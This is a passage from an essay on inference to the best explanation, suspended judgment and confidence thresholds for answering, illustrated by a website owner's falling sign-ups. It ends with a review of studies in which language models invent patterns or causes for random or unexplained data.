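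By contrast, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that a failed search for alternatives can support a theory, even when nobody can test it directly. They consider the unknown number of alternatives that would fit the existing data and meet the scientists' other requirements. They assume that the more of these there are, the more likely scientists are to find one and the less likely their existing theory is to be right. Either probability may stay the same for some increases in the number, but neither may move the other way, and both must change for some increases. It follows that failing to find an alternative makes the theory more probable, even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that isn't certain.

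They call a theory "right" if it agrees with all past and future observations, which is a weaker requirement than being true. They count two theories with the same predictions as one, because otherwise anyone could produce endless alternatives by adding parts that don't affect what people observe.

To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose a theory is equally likely to have few alternatives or many. It has a 90% chance of being right if there are few and 30% if there are many, so its probability before any search is 60%. A search for alternatives fails 90% of the time if there are few and 50% of the time if there are many. After one failed search, the theory's probability rises to about 69%. But if the problem is so hard that a search would fail 99% of the time with few alternatives and 95% of the time with many, one failed search raises the probability only to about 61%.

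Scientists often don't know how hard their problem is, and a failed search is also evidence that it is hard. If the easier and the harder problem in this example are equally likely to begin with, one failed search raises the probability of the theory from 60% to 64% and the probability of the harder problem from 50% to 58%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is significant only if the failure supports the theory more than it supports the claim that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and they have no general proof that it does.

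One proposal is to look at the track record of similar theories. If theories from the same research program have repeatedly made successful predictions, there are probably few equally good alternatives to them, because that success would be surprising if each had many. Particle physicists had such a record when they were looking for the Higgs particle. From the 1980s they were confident that experiments would find something like it, because nobody could see another way to account for the data. They were less confident in any specific version of the theory. The support went to the general principle, because they had looked hard for alternatives to it.

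For the deepest theories, such evidence may take generations to arrive. It could include long stability despite vigorous attempts to find alternatives, and research funding for people who reject the dominant view. Ruhmkorff compares today's scientists to masons who start a cathedral they will never see finished. He tentatively argues that, until the evidence arrives, scientists may be optimistic or pessimistic about the catch-all, within limits, partly because some of them would work less well on a theory they thought was probably false. That may be a good reason to let them be hopeful, but it isn't evidence that their theories are true. The owner doesn't need this latitude, because she can check her visitor report this afternoon.

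### A credence in place of suspended judgment

If people can have reasonable credences in the catch-all, a Bayesian can claim that they don't also need to suspend judgment. Suppose the owner gives 25% to the form, 10% to a foreign holiday, 5% to a new competitor and 60% to something else. She won't tell anyone that the form is broken or pay to have it rebuilt, and she has a good reason to keep looking. A Bayesian can add that her numbers are more useful than "I don't know", because they also show how much she doesn't know and which cause she would check first. Once the true cause comes out, someone can also score her 60% for accuracy, which is hard to do with "I don't know".

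The best reply is that putting 60% on "something else" is an opinion about the answer, not a neutral stance. Norton argues in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that probabilities run from belief to disbelief and leave no room for ignorance. If you take probability away from one hypothesis, you have to give it to the others. Suppose someone knows nothing about a stranger's website and gives each of three proposed causes only 10%, because nothing supports any of them. That commits them to 70% for something else, which nothing supports either. They could instead treat all four possibilities equally, at 25% each. But if they then split "the form" into "the form on phones" and "the form on computers", the same policy gives each of the five possibilities 20%, so the catch-all drops from 25% to 20% for no reason.

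A Bayesian can answer by using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. De Canson thinks this approach deserves attention, and Wenmackers and Romeijn use an extreme form of it when they leave τ without a value. The person who knows nothing would have a wide range, which would distinguish them from an owner with 200 explained drops on record.

A credence in the catch-all, even one given as a range, can replace suspended judgment as a reason not to name a cause, but it doesn't show whether the reasoner means to come back to the question. The owner who decided to wait for the log could have had the same credences if she had given up and gone home. McGrath and Friedman treat the difference between waiting and giving up as central to suspending judgment.

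A range of probabilities for the catch-all may also fail to settle whether to name a cause. Suppose the form is three times as probable as the other listed causes together, and the owner can say only that the catch-all is between 10% and 60%. The form's probability is then between 30% and about 68%, so she can't tell whether it is more likely than not to be the cause. Opening her visitor report would probably narrow that range more than thinking harder about the catch-all's probability.

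## Answering only when the expected score favors it

Even if the website owner knew the exact probability that the form was to blame, she would still have to decide how high it must be before she gives that answer. One way is to treat answering as a bet that gains points if the answer is right and loses points if it is wrong, and declining to answer as not betting.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

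William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), distinguished the duty to gain truth from the duty to avoid error, which people tend to confuse. A person who cared about only one of them could believe everything to gain truth, or believe nothing to avoid error. James was answering the English mathematician William Clifford, who thought it better to suspend judgment forever than to believe on insufficient evidence. James thought our errors were "surely not such awfully solemn things," and compared Clifford's position to a general telling his soldiers to keep out of battle so as not to risk a single wound.

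James wanted to defend religious faith, but he was much more cautious about ordinary facts. In science, he thought, people should nearly always wait for the evidence, because there is seldom any hurry. Judges often can't wait, so they decide on the best evidence they have. Still, he insisted that someone who waits also risks missing a truth. If the owner's form is broken and she says nothing, it keeps losing sign-ups.

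Later philosophers put numbers on the two aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an approach, begun by Carl Hempel in 1962, in which a true belief scores R, a false one scores −W, and suspending judgment scores 0. Believing something then has a higher expected score than suspending judgment whenever your credence in it is above W/(R + W). Hempel set R and W equal, which puts the threshold at one half. If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is two thirds.

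### Deriving the threshold

Engineers use the same kind of rule for machines. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) deals with classifiers that may abstain, or "reject" an input. Under Chow's rule, a classifier finds the most probable class and answers only if that class's probability reaches a threshold (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, 2000). Raising the threshold prevents some errors, but the classifier also rejects some inputs it would have classified correctly. Chow proved that his rule gives the best possible tradeoff between errors and rejections if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

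Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −k. If the answer has probability p of being right, then:

Expected score of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = (1 + k)p − k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means:

p > k / (1 + k)

Someone who wants a particular threshold t can work backward to the penalty. Setting t = k/(1 + k) and solving for k gives:

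k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 99% a penalty of 99. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing is always at least as good as not answering, which is a common complaint about the tests used to compare language models. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, use the formula for k to train a model that takes its threshold from the user's request. They also show that the threshold sets a minimum accuracy for the answers given. A reasoner with accurate credences that answers only above 75% will be right at least 75% of the time when it answers, and usually more often, because it will be nearly sure of some answers.

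A reward for abstaining makes silence more attractive. If abstaining scores a, answering is better only when (1 + k)p − k is above a, so the threshold becomes:

p > (k + a) / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 and a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 75% to 80%. If the reward reached 1, abstaining would be at least as good as giving an answer certain to be correct, so the reasoner would never have a reason to answer.

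### What the owner should say

Suppose that at four o'clock on the third low Tuesday the owner has a credence of 0.50 that the form is to blame, 0.30 that the holiday is, 0.05 that the fall was chance and 0.15 that the cause is something unlisted. Suppose too that only one of these can be right. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty for an error is 3, and her options compare as follows:

"The form": 0.50 − 3 × 0.50 = −1.0

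"The form or the holiday": 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.2

Saying nothing: 0

Naming the form is the worst of the three options, even though the form is the most probable cause. The weaker answer is better than either naming the form or saying nothing, and it tells her which two things to check.

This way of scoring rewards vague answers. "The form, the holiday, chance or something else" is certain to be right, so its expected score is 1, the highest possible, but she learns nothing from it. To avoid this, whoever sets the scores has to say in advance which answers are specific enough to count, or give more credit for specific ones.

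The philosopher Isaac Levi did the latter in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. In the simplest form of his method, the reasoner starts from a list of n possible answers and values a conclusion at its probability minus q times the fraction of the list it leaves open. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how bold the reasoner is. The best policy is to rule out every possibility with a probability below q/n and conclude that the truth is among the rest. The owner has four possibilities, so if she is as bold as Levi allows (q = 1), she rules out anything below 0.25 and concludes that it was the form or the holiday. At q = 0.5 she rules out only chance. At q = 0.1 she rules out nothing, which amounts to suspending judgment.

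For Levi, suspension of judgment comes in degrees. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) explains that, on his view, someone who suspends judgment between two views keeps only what they have in common, and that this option is always open. Accepting "the form or the holiday" is therefore already a partial suspension of judgment.

A weakness of Levi's method is that the result depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. Suppose the owner, at q = 0.5, splits "something unlisted" into "something on my site" and "something elsewhere", at 0.075 each. She now has five possibilities, so she rules out everything below 0.1, including both halves of the catch-all, and dismisses every unlisted cause without having learned anything. Levi thought that the purpose of an inquiry determines the right list. That may work for known causes, but it is hard to say how many possibilities "something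 unlisted" should count as.

Engineers have also studied programs that can give several answers at once, such as "4 or 9" for a badly written digit. According to Ha (1997), in *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, a program makes the fewest errors for a given average number of answers if it keeps every class whose probability is above a fixed threshold, or only the most probable class if none is. This rule is very close to Levi's, and it did better than two rules of thumb in Ha's tests on handwritten digits.

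Ordinary guesses seem to follow a similar pattern. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, imagine a student who can choose among four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a sensible guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is strange, although it is slightly more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%). Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and that a guess which includes one possibility should include every more probable one. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the idea of a tradeoff but thinks they work it out incorrectly.

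On this account, "the form" is a good guess for the owner at 50% probability, while "the form or something unlisted" is a bad guess even at 65%. But a guess commits her to very little. If her developer will start rebuilding the form as soon as she names it, a wrong answer carries a much higher penalty than a wrong guess does.

### Why not just report the credences?

The owner could avoid choosing an answer by giving all four numbers. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should do this. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis "this batch is free of live virus" doesn't specify who will receive it. So the scientist can't know how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist's job is to assign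 a probability, which other people should use to decide what to do.

Reporting credences is good advice whenever the listener can use them. A consultant who tells the owner "50% the form, 30% the holiday, 5% chance, 15% something else" has told her more than one who says "the form or the holiday". But the owner then has to apply her own thresholds for acting, which is an advantage if she knows the costs better than the consultant does. She might test the form if there were a 5% chance it was broken, but pay for a new one only at 90%.

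Giving probabilities isn't always practical, though. A full explanation of the fall might consist of a dozen claims about what broke, when, and for which visitors, and few people want a probability for each. The consultant still has to decide which claims to include. Richard Rudner, one of the philosophers Jeffrey was answering, argued more generally that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. That argument seems weaker, because someone can be 50% confident of something without holding any belief about their own confidence.

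### Do the stakes decide what to believe?

Rudner also argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory might accept a batch of roller-skate ball bearings but reject a batch of vaccine, even if both had the same probability of being free of defects. Many people find it disturbing to extend this to belief. The price of a new form doesn't affect whether the old one is broken, so it seems wrong for the price to affect whether the owner believes it is broken.

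Under the threshold rule, the penalty doesn't affect her credences. If the penalty fell from 3 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to one third, and naming the form would have an expected score of 0.25. She would then have a reason to name it, though her confidence would be unchanged. So the rule seems unobjectionable as a rule about what to say or do.

The expected-score rule is more controversial when applied to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consequence that the philosopher Thomas Kelly noticed. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.65. Someone who values a true belief at 1 and a false one at −2 has a threshold of about 0.67 and should suspend judgment. Someone who values them at 2 and −3 has a threshold of 0.6 and should believe. If both sets of values are reasonable, the same evidence can make belief right for one person and wrong for another.

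Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, describe a case where a tie between believing and suspending judgment seems acceptable. Your friend, an average student in every respect, is starting a PhD, and about one student in four never finishes. You suspend judgment on whether your friend will finish. At a threshold of 75%, believing that they will finish would have the same expected score as suspending judgment, and it seems reasonable for a loyal friend to believe and for a cautious one to suspend judgment.

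In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst counts only the value of being accurate, not practical consequences, but he lets that value depend on the question. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people have one each. Most of us would answer "Steve" to "Who do you think will win?" but "lose" to "Do you think Steve will win or lose?" Dorst's explanation is that the "who" question asks for a name and so lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. "What do you think caused the fall?" may work the same way. If so, the owner can answer "the form" at 50% confidence without being careless, though she would be careless to answer yes to "Are you sure enough to replace it?" at the same confidence.

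### When the credences are wrong

The rule needs good probabilities, but they don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. At a threshold of 0.8, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. Similarly, the owner's probability for the form can be quite wrong without changing her decision, as long as it stays below 0.75, where she shouldn't name it.

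"The form or the holiday" is much more fragile, because its probability of 0.80 is close to the 0.75 threshold. If she raises her credence in an unlisted cause above about 20% and lowers the others in proportion, this answer falls below the threshold and silence becomes the better choice. A record of four missed causes in 20 drops would put that credence at about 20%.

A higher threshold can make up for general overconfidence, but not for every kind of error. If the owner overestimates the probability of faults on her own site and underestimates that of events elsewhere, she needs a higher threshold for blaming the form than for blaming the holiday. Fumera and colleagues show that no single threshold can correct a program that overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another. They tested separate thresholds for each class on a program that used aerial and radar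 images of farmland near Feltwell, England, to distinguish sugar beets, potatoes, carrots, stubble and bare soil. For the same share of rejected inputs, the separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule. The gain may be overstated, because they chose the thresholds on the test data, and five adjustable thresholds can fit a set of data better than one.

### The views compared

At four o'clock, before she has seen the log or her visitor report, the main views give the owner different advice:

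| View | What she may conclude or should do |
|---|---|
| Harman | Conclude that the form is broken |
| Lipton and Musgrave | Conclude that the form is broken, if that explanation is good enough |
| Kuipers | Conclude only that the form is closer to the truth than its rivals |
| Van Fraassen | Not believe it merely because it explains the fall best |
| Dellsén | Treat the form as a working hypothesis and look for rivals |
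| Davey | Open the visitor report before believing anything |
| Salmon | Say that the form is five thirds as probable as the holiday |
| Simion | Withhold belief but lean toward the form |
| Friedman | Suspend judgment and keep inquiring |
| McGrath | Be agnostic about the form, and put off judging until six |
| Standard Bayesian | Hold the four credences |
| Threshold of 0.75 | Answer "the form or the holiday" |

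Some of these differences come from the catch-all. To apply the threshold rule, she needs the catch-all's probability, here 0.15, or at least a limit on it. She can use Salmon's method to compare the form with the holiday without that number, but not to judge whether either is probable enough to name. If she can't say whether the catch-all is nearer 10% or 40%, Dellsén's and Davey's advice to keep looking is more useful than the formula.

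The views also differ on whether suspended judgment adds anything to credence. Dorst argues that suspended judgment can't differ in accuracy from having no belief. Neither state's score depends on what is true, so if one scored higher, it would always be the better choice. Friedman and McGrath can reply that the difference lies in what the reasoner does next. The scores above leave this out because they are for a case where four o'clock is her only chance to answer. If there is an even chance that the log will settle the matter, waiting has an expected score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.2 for answering now, because she can still say nothing if the log doesn't help. A Bayesian can include the value of waiting, but only by adding plans to the credences.

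Finally, someone has to decide how heavily to penalize errors, because the aim of having true beliefs doesn't settle it. If a true belief gained more than a false one lost, you would do better to believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails than to believe neither, which is absurd. *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism* (Steinberger, 2018) argues that this doesn't show that accuracy itself favors caution. Nobody can say which set of beliefs is more accurate overall until they have decided how much an error counts against a truth.

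James left the choice of penalty for a wrong answer largely to temperament. Schroeder bases it on how bad a false belief would be compared with having none, and Jeffrey leaves it to whoever has to act. The owner pays for the rebuild if it turns out to be needless, and she loses sign-ups if she waits too long, so she is better placed to set the penalty than her advisers. A developer who charges by the hour may set a lower one, because even a needless rebuild is paid work.

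## Do language models invent explanations for random or unexplained data?

The owner might ask a language model instead of the developer why sign-ups fell. The model has no financial interest in the answer, but it may still name a cause that her figures don't support. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving models problems that a careful reasoner would decline to solve, such as finding the rule behind random numbers or picking a diagnosis from a list that omits the right one.

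In many of these experiments, the model may invent an explanation only because it was asked for one, as when a researcher asks for the pattern in some random numbers. The answer is still wrong, but rewording the question can fix that kind of error. The evidence that models tend to invent explanations is stronger when the model could have answered "random", "uncertain" or "none of the above" but named a cause anyway.

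### Rules for random numbers

In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that people suppose there is more order in the world than they find. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested whether language models do the same. They showed five models 724 series of five numbers and asked them to describe the regularity in each series in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, like 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Others followed a rule except that one number was off by one. A hundred were random, like 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, and another hundred were random except that each number was larger than the last.

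The researchers then had OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, judge all the answers. For a random series, o3 could accept either a working rule or the answer that the series was random. All five models got every evenly spaced series right, but o3 accepted only 26.8% of their answers for random series. On average, the models called a random series random 12.8% of the time. Some of the rules that o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini proposed involved tarot, football players or telephone country codes, and did not fit the numbers.

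Next, the researchers added a sentence allowing the models to answer that a series was random if they found no significant regularity. The models then called 75.8% of the random series random, up from 12.8%. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong rule for a random series, measured as the share of its answers that o3 rejected.

| Model | Wrong rules, original prompt | Wrong rules, "random" allowed |
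|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 48% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% |

Four of the five models, then, gave most of their wrong rules because the prompt demanded a rule. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, invented rules at the same rate even when it could easily decline to give one. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

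When o3 judged its own 100 answers to the original prompt for random series, it accepted only 52. These were the 28 answers that called the series random and 24 of the 72 that proposed a rule. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognized them as incorrect. This slightly overstates the result, because the judging prompt included how the series had been generated, which o3 didn't know when it was looking for a rule. But o3 didn't need that information to check whether a rule produces five given numbers, so it could have caught many of these mistakes before answering.

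Strictly speaking, every one of these series has a rule. For any five numbers there is a polynomial of degree four or less that produces them all. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, counting positions from n = 0, it is:

2 + 31n − 55n(n−1)/2 + 95n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − 125n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24

According to this formula, the next number is −68. But the formula has five adjustable coefficients, so it can be made to fit any five numbers, and the fit is no evidence of a pattern. Ishikawa and colleagues say they used five numbers partly because a cubic can fit any four, but a fourth-degree polynomial can fit any five. A model could therefore have given a correct but worthless rule for every series. The rules that o3 rejected were still wrong, because they didn't fit the numbers they were supposed to describe.

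Permission to answer "random" can also lead a model to give that answer too readily. The series 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 differs by one number from 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, where the steps grow by one each time. With permission, o4-mini called 59% of such series random, and the scoring counted those answers as successes. A better answer would mention the near-pattern, just as the geologists who rejected Wegener's theory should have kept the matching coastlines in mind.

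A useful rule is also simpler than the data it explains. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether models look for such rules by giving them facts about made-up kinds of creatures and asking for hypotheses to explain some observations. The seven models, which included GPT-5.4, did well when one hypothesis was enough and the made-up world was simple. In harder cases, they often gave hypotheses that explained all the observations but weren't the simplest. To illustrate with real animals, a model might propose that all rats are mammals and all squirrels are mammals, when "all rodents are mammals" would cover both.

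The simpler answer scores better in this test, but it is also a broader claim, because it covers hamsters that nobody has observed. A model that limits its answer to rats and squirrels could be showing some caution. Every problem in the test has a hidden explanation, so a poor answer means the model chose a poor explanation, not that it invented one where none existed.

### Causes for an unusual day

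The owner's question is more like the questions people ask about their own health data. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used phone records and self-reported moods from American college students. They picked 829 cases in which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low on one day. Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained each case under two prompts and with three amounts of evidence, for a total of 14,922 explanations.

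A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, where a "yes" meant that the explanation went beyond the evidence. An explanation's score is the share of "yes" answers. The questions fall into five groups. The right-hand column gives the average scores across the three sets of student data when the prompt only asked what may have caused the unusual day.

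| Group | Questions | Example of a fault | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | Naming a cause that the data don't support | 0.30–0.39 |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting a guess as clear or established | 0.23–0.26 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring anxiety or burnout from a few signals | 0.17–0.22 |
| Missing data | 3 | Treating a gap in the data as a normal day | 0.02–0.04 |
| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order | About 0 |

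The overall averages were between 0.14 and 0.17, or two to three faults out of 16. They are low partly because they include questions about timing, which the models almost never got wrong. Typically a model described the low day correctly and then attributed it to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal, which nobody had measured.

The second prompt included instructions to keep to the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference, and express uncertainty where the evidence was weak. This lowered the average scores by 37% to 42%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5-nano, whose scores fell by about 60%. Qwen's scores fell by only 6% to 18%, and Llama's, which were already low, rose in a few conditions.

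Giving the models more evidence helped less reliably than giving them instructions. The researchers started with data on activity, sleep and mood, then added signals such as phone use and conversations, and finally context such as location, the academic calendar or, for one group of students, deadlines. For that group, the average score stayed at 0.17 as evidence was added. The average fell from about 0.16 to 0.13 in the second dataset and from 0.17 to 0.10 in the third, but GPT-5-nano's score in the second rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Zhu and colleagues think extra context can ground an explanation, but can also supply material for a story. If a student slept badly and had an essay due, a model can easily blame the essay, though nothing in the data shows that it kept the student awake. The same might happen if the owner told a model that she had redesigned her site in the spring.

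One problem with the study is that it counts a day as unusual if the student's figure is at least one standard deviation below their recent average. If the figures follow a normal distribution, that happens about one day in six by chance. Many of these days probably had no special cause, and "this is within your usual range" would have been a good answer.

The scoring can also count a proposed cause as a fault, even if the model doesn't assert it. Zhu and colleagues hold that "may suggest stress" can still go too far if nothing in the data points to stress. But the first prompt was a request for what *may* have caused the low day, and listing stress as a possibility answers it. Some of the high scores for unsupported causes therefore come from models following the prompt. The faults that remained under the stricter prompt, at 0.08 to 0.10 overall, are better evidence that these models add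 causes on their own.

The accuracy of the scores is also uncertain. Two of the researchers rated 100 of the explanations themselves and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether an explanation had any fault, but that figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with Claude.

### Drugs that make no difference

Psychologists have long studied how people come to believe in useless treatments. In a typical experiment, people read about a series of patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom didn't, and then rate how well the drug works. If 40% recovered in both groups, the drug appears to make no difference, but many people still rate it as somewhat effective.

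Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 such cases as written lists of 20 to 100 patients. The models rated effectiveness on a scale where 0 meant not effective, 50 quite effective and 100 totally effective. GPT-4o-Mini's median rating was 75.7, and it never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median was 50, with zeros in 4.6% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 45, with zeros in 20.5%. These models were already old when the study came out, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

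Equal recovery rates are evidence that the drug doesn't work, and the evidence gets stronger with more patients, although Carro and colleagues describe these as cases with too little information to establish a causal link. Suppose that 40% of patients are known to recover without the drug, that half of those in the list took it, and that the drug either does nothing or raises recovery to 60%. With 20 patients, four recoveries among the ten who took the drug are 2.25 times as likely if it does nothing as if it works. With 100 patients, 20 recoveries among 50 are about 58 times as likely. A model that answered "I can't tell" to the longer lists would also have been wrong.

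Prior knowledge could have influenced the ratings more on the shorter lists. Some cases involved established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and 20 patients wouldn't change a doctor's mind about paracetamol. But prior knowledge can't explain the results as a whole, because the models rated drugs with invented names at least as highly, if anything slightly higher.

It is harder to rule out that the wording of the scale affected the ratings. The researchers asked for a number from 1 to 100, although the right answer was 0, and they acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale. This could turn some zeros into small numbers, but it would not easily explain a rating of 75. The models could have given the drugs very low ratings, so the experiment shows more than compliance. However, it shows models misreading evidence they had rather than inventing an explanation for something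 unexplained.

### Suspicious timing

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) wrote two stories in which one event comes suspiciously soon before another. In one, a surge of emails precedes a promotion decision. In the other, business owners' visits precede a price rise. A hundred people and nine models rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

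The people gave an average rating of 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, gave 6.24. Asking the models to reason step by step brought their average closer to the human one, but it was still 11% higher.

The researchers also gave four of the models changed versions of the stories. When the promotion decision came before the emails, and the price decisions before the visits, the ratings fell to about 2.6. When the stories included records showing that the events were connected, GPT-5.2 rated the connection at 6.98. So the models were responding to evidence, but GPT-5.2 treated a suspicious sequence almost as if it were proof.

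The right answer may not be 4, because suspicious timing is some evidence of a connection, and a rating of 5 might be reasonable. A rating above 6 is harder to defend because it leaves little room for coincidence. The researchers left out answers without a numerical rating, so the averages don't include refusals to rate a story. But a model could still express doubt by answering 4, so the results are fairly good evidence that models tend to see connections that the stories don't establish.

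Mai and colleagues also lowered the ratings without rewording the stories. They recorded how putting a reminder about uncertainty in the prompt changed three open models' internal activity, then added a small part of that change while the models answered the original prompt. Gemma's average rating fell from 5.12 to 4.04 and Llama's from 5.94 to 4.48. The quality of the answers fell by about 5%.

Another part of the study is less convincing. People and models read 26 statements about the members of one community, 18 of them favorable, and 13 about the members of another, 9 of them favorable. They then chose a teammate from one of the two. The proportion of favorable statements was the same for both communities, so the researchers took 50% as the neutral result. People chose the community with fewer statements 46% of the time, and models only 15%.

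But the larger record is slightly better evidence of good character. Someone who had no idea beforehand how often members of either community behave well could use a standard rule that adds one good and one bad act to each record. The estimates would then be 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger community and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but a reasoner who must choose has no better way to break the tie. The researchers also discarded answers that made no choice, so this task mostly measures how models choose when they have to.

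### When the right answer is missing

Van Fraassen's bad lot has a direct equivalent in medicine: a doctor may choose carefully among several diagnoses that are all wrong. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested this in October 2026 with 70 descriptions of patients, mostly with rare diseases of the joints and immune system. Each description came with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses proposed by other AI systems. In 18 of the 70 cases, none of the proposed diagnoses was correct, so these were naturally occurring bad lots.

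The researchers added "None of the above" to every list and asked which option was the most likely diagnosis. GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, picked the correct diagnosis in 43 of the 52 cases where the list included it. In the 18 cases where the list didn't, it never chose "None of the above". GPT-6 Luna chose "None of the above" in four of those 18.

Luna took part as a decision model, returning a probability for each option instead of writing text, as did four models built for that purpose. In the 18 cases with no correct diagnosis on the list, Microsoft's model chose "None of the above" three times, and two others never did. The fourth, Laya, chose it in nine of those cases, but also in 32 of the 52 cases with a correct diagnosis on the list, a slightly higher rate.

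This is the clearest evidence that some current models name a cause when they should reject every candidate, since they could have chosen "None of the above." But 18 cases is a small sample. A model that recognized a missing diagnosis 15% of the time would still miss all 18 about once in 20 tries. The models were also asked for the *most likely* option, so a model that gave one disease 45% and "None of the above" 40% would be right to name the disease, even though the patient probably didn't have it.

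The researchers also ran the cases without "None of the above", which made every answer to the 18 bad lots wrong. A confidence threshold that accepted only answers with a probability of at least 90% would still have let through at least one wrong diagnosis in six of the nine setups they tested. When a model's probabilities cover only the listed options, the catch-all gets no probability, so a threshold can't protect against a missing answer unless the model lowers its confidence in some other way. As Madrid-García and colleagues point out, clinics need to design the options as carefully as the thresholds.

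A list that always contains the right answer also makes models look better than they are. In *ROUNDS (2026)*, seven models answered medical questions with and without multiple-choice options. Their average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of questions about skin conditions, it was 79.7% with options and 44.3% without. Some of the difference must come from the list itself, since a model can recognize a diagnosis there that it would never have thought of. The owner gives a model the same kind of help when she lists three causes and asks which is right, but her list can mislead the model if she has left out the newsletter.

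The same difference appears outside medicine. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 27 existing collections of problems that call for explanations. In one collection of everyday cause-and-effect questions, the models picked the right explanation from a list about 83% of the time but wrote an acceptable one only about 48%of the time.

Models can also fail to answer "neither" when it is correct, for a reason that has little to do with inventing causes. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave four older models a general rule and an observation, and asked for the best explanation of the observation. In one problem, the rule is that everything waterproof is sold at a certain shop, and the observation is that these shoes are waterproof. The models could answer that the shop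 sells the shoes, that it doesn't, or that neither statement is a good explanation.

The right answer is the last one. The rule implies that the shop sells the shoes, but being sold there doesn't explain why they are waterproof. Half of the 216 problems were of this sort. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got none of these 108 right, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model got one each, and the smaller Llama model got 13. With eight worked examples, the larger Llama's accuracy on these problems rose to 63%, while the other three models stayed below 3%.

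In each of the "neither" problems, one of the other options follows logically from the given information. GPT-4 very often chose that option, as if the task were to draw a conclusion. It was able to choose "neither" and did so correctly in 44% of the comparable problems about drawing conclusions, again without worked examples. So the result mainly reflects confusion between what follows from a fact and what explains it. In the shoe example, this mistake would mean saying something true about the shoes that doesn't answer the question.

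### Keeping the first explanation

A premature explanation does less harm if the reasoner gives it up when better evidence arrives. One collection of cases in Salimi and colleagues' study tests whether models do this. In each case, a model has to identify the hacking group behind some malicious activity. It receives the evidence in four to six batches and names a group after each.

In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Based on each model's accuracy figures, the first answer was wrong in 326 runs, and the model ended with the right group in only seven of those. Two runs went from right to wrong. The smallest model changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never found the right group.

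The researchers required a name after every batch, so the early answers show compliance. That requirement doesn't explain why the models kept their wrong answers, but they may have had no better candidate, in which case repeating a weak guess was reasonable. Without a record of the models' confidence, nobody can tell whether a model ignored the later evidence or became less confident but still considered the same answer the most likely. The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or minimized it where they couldn't turn it off, and ran each case only once per model.

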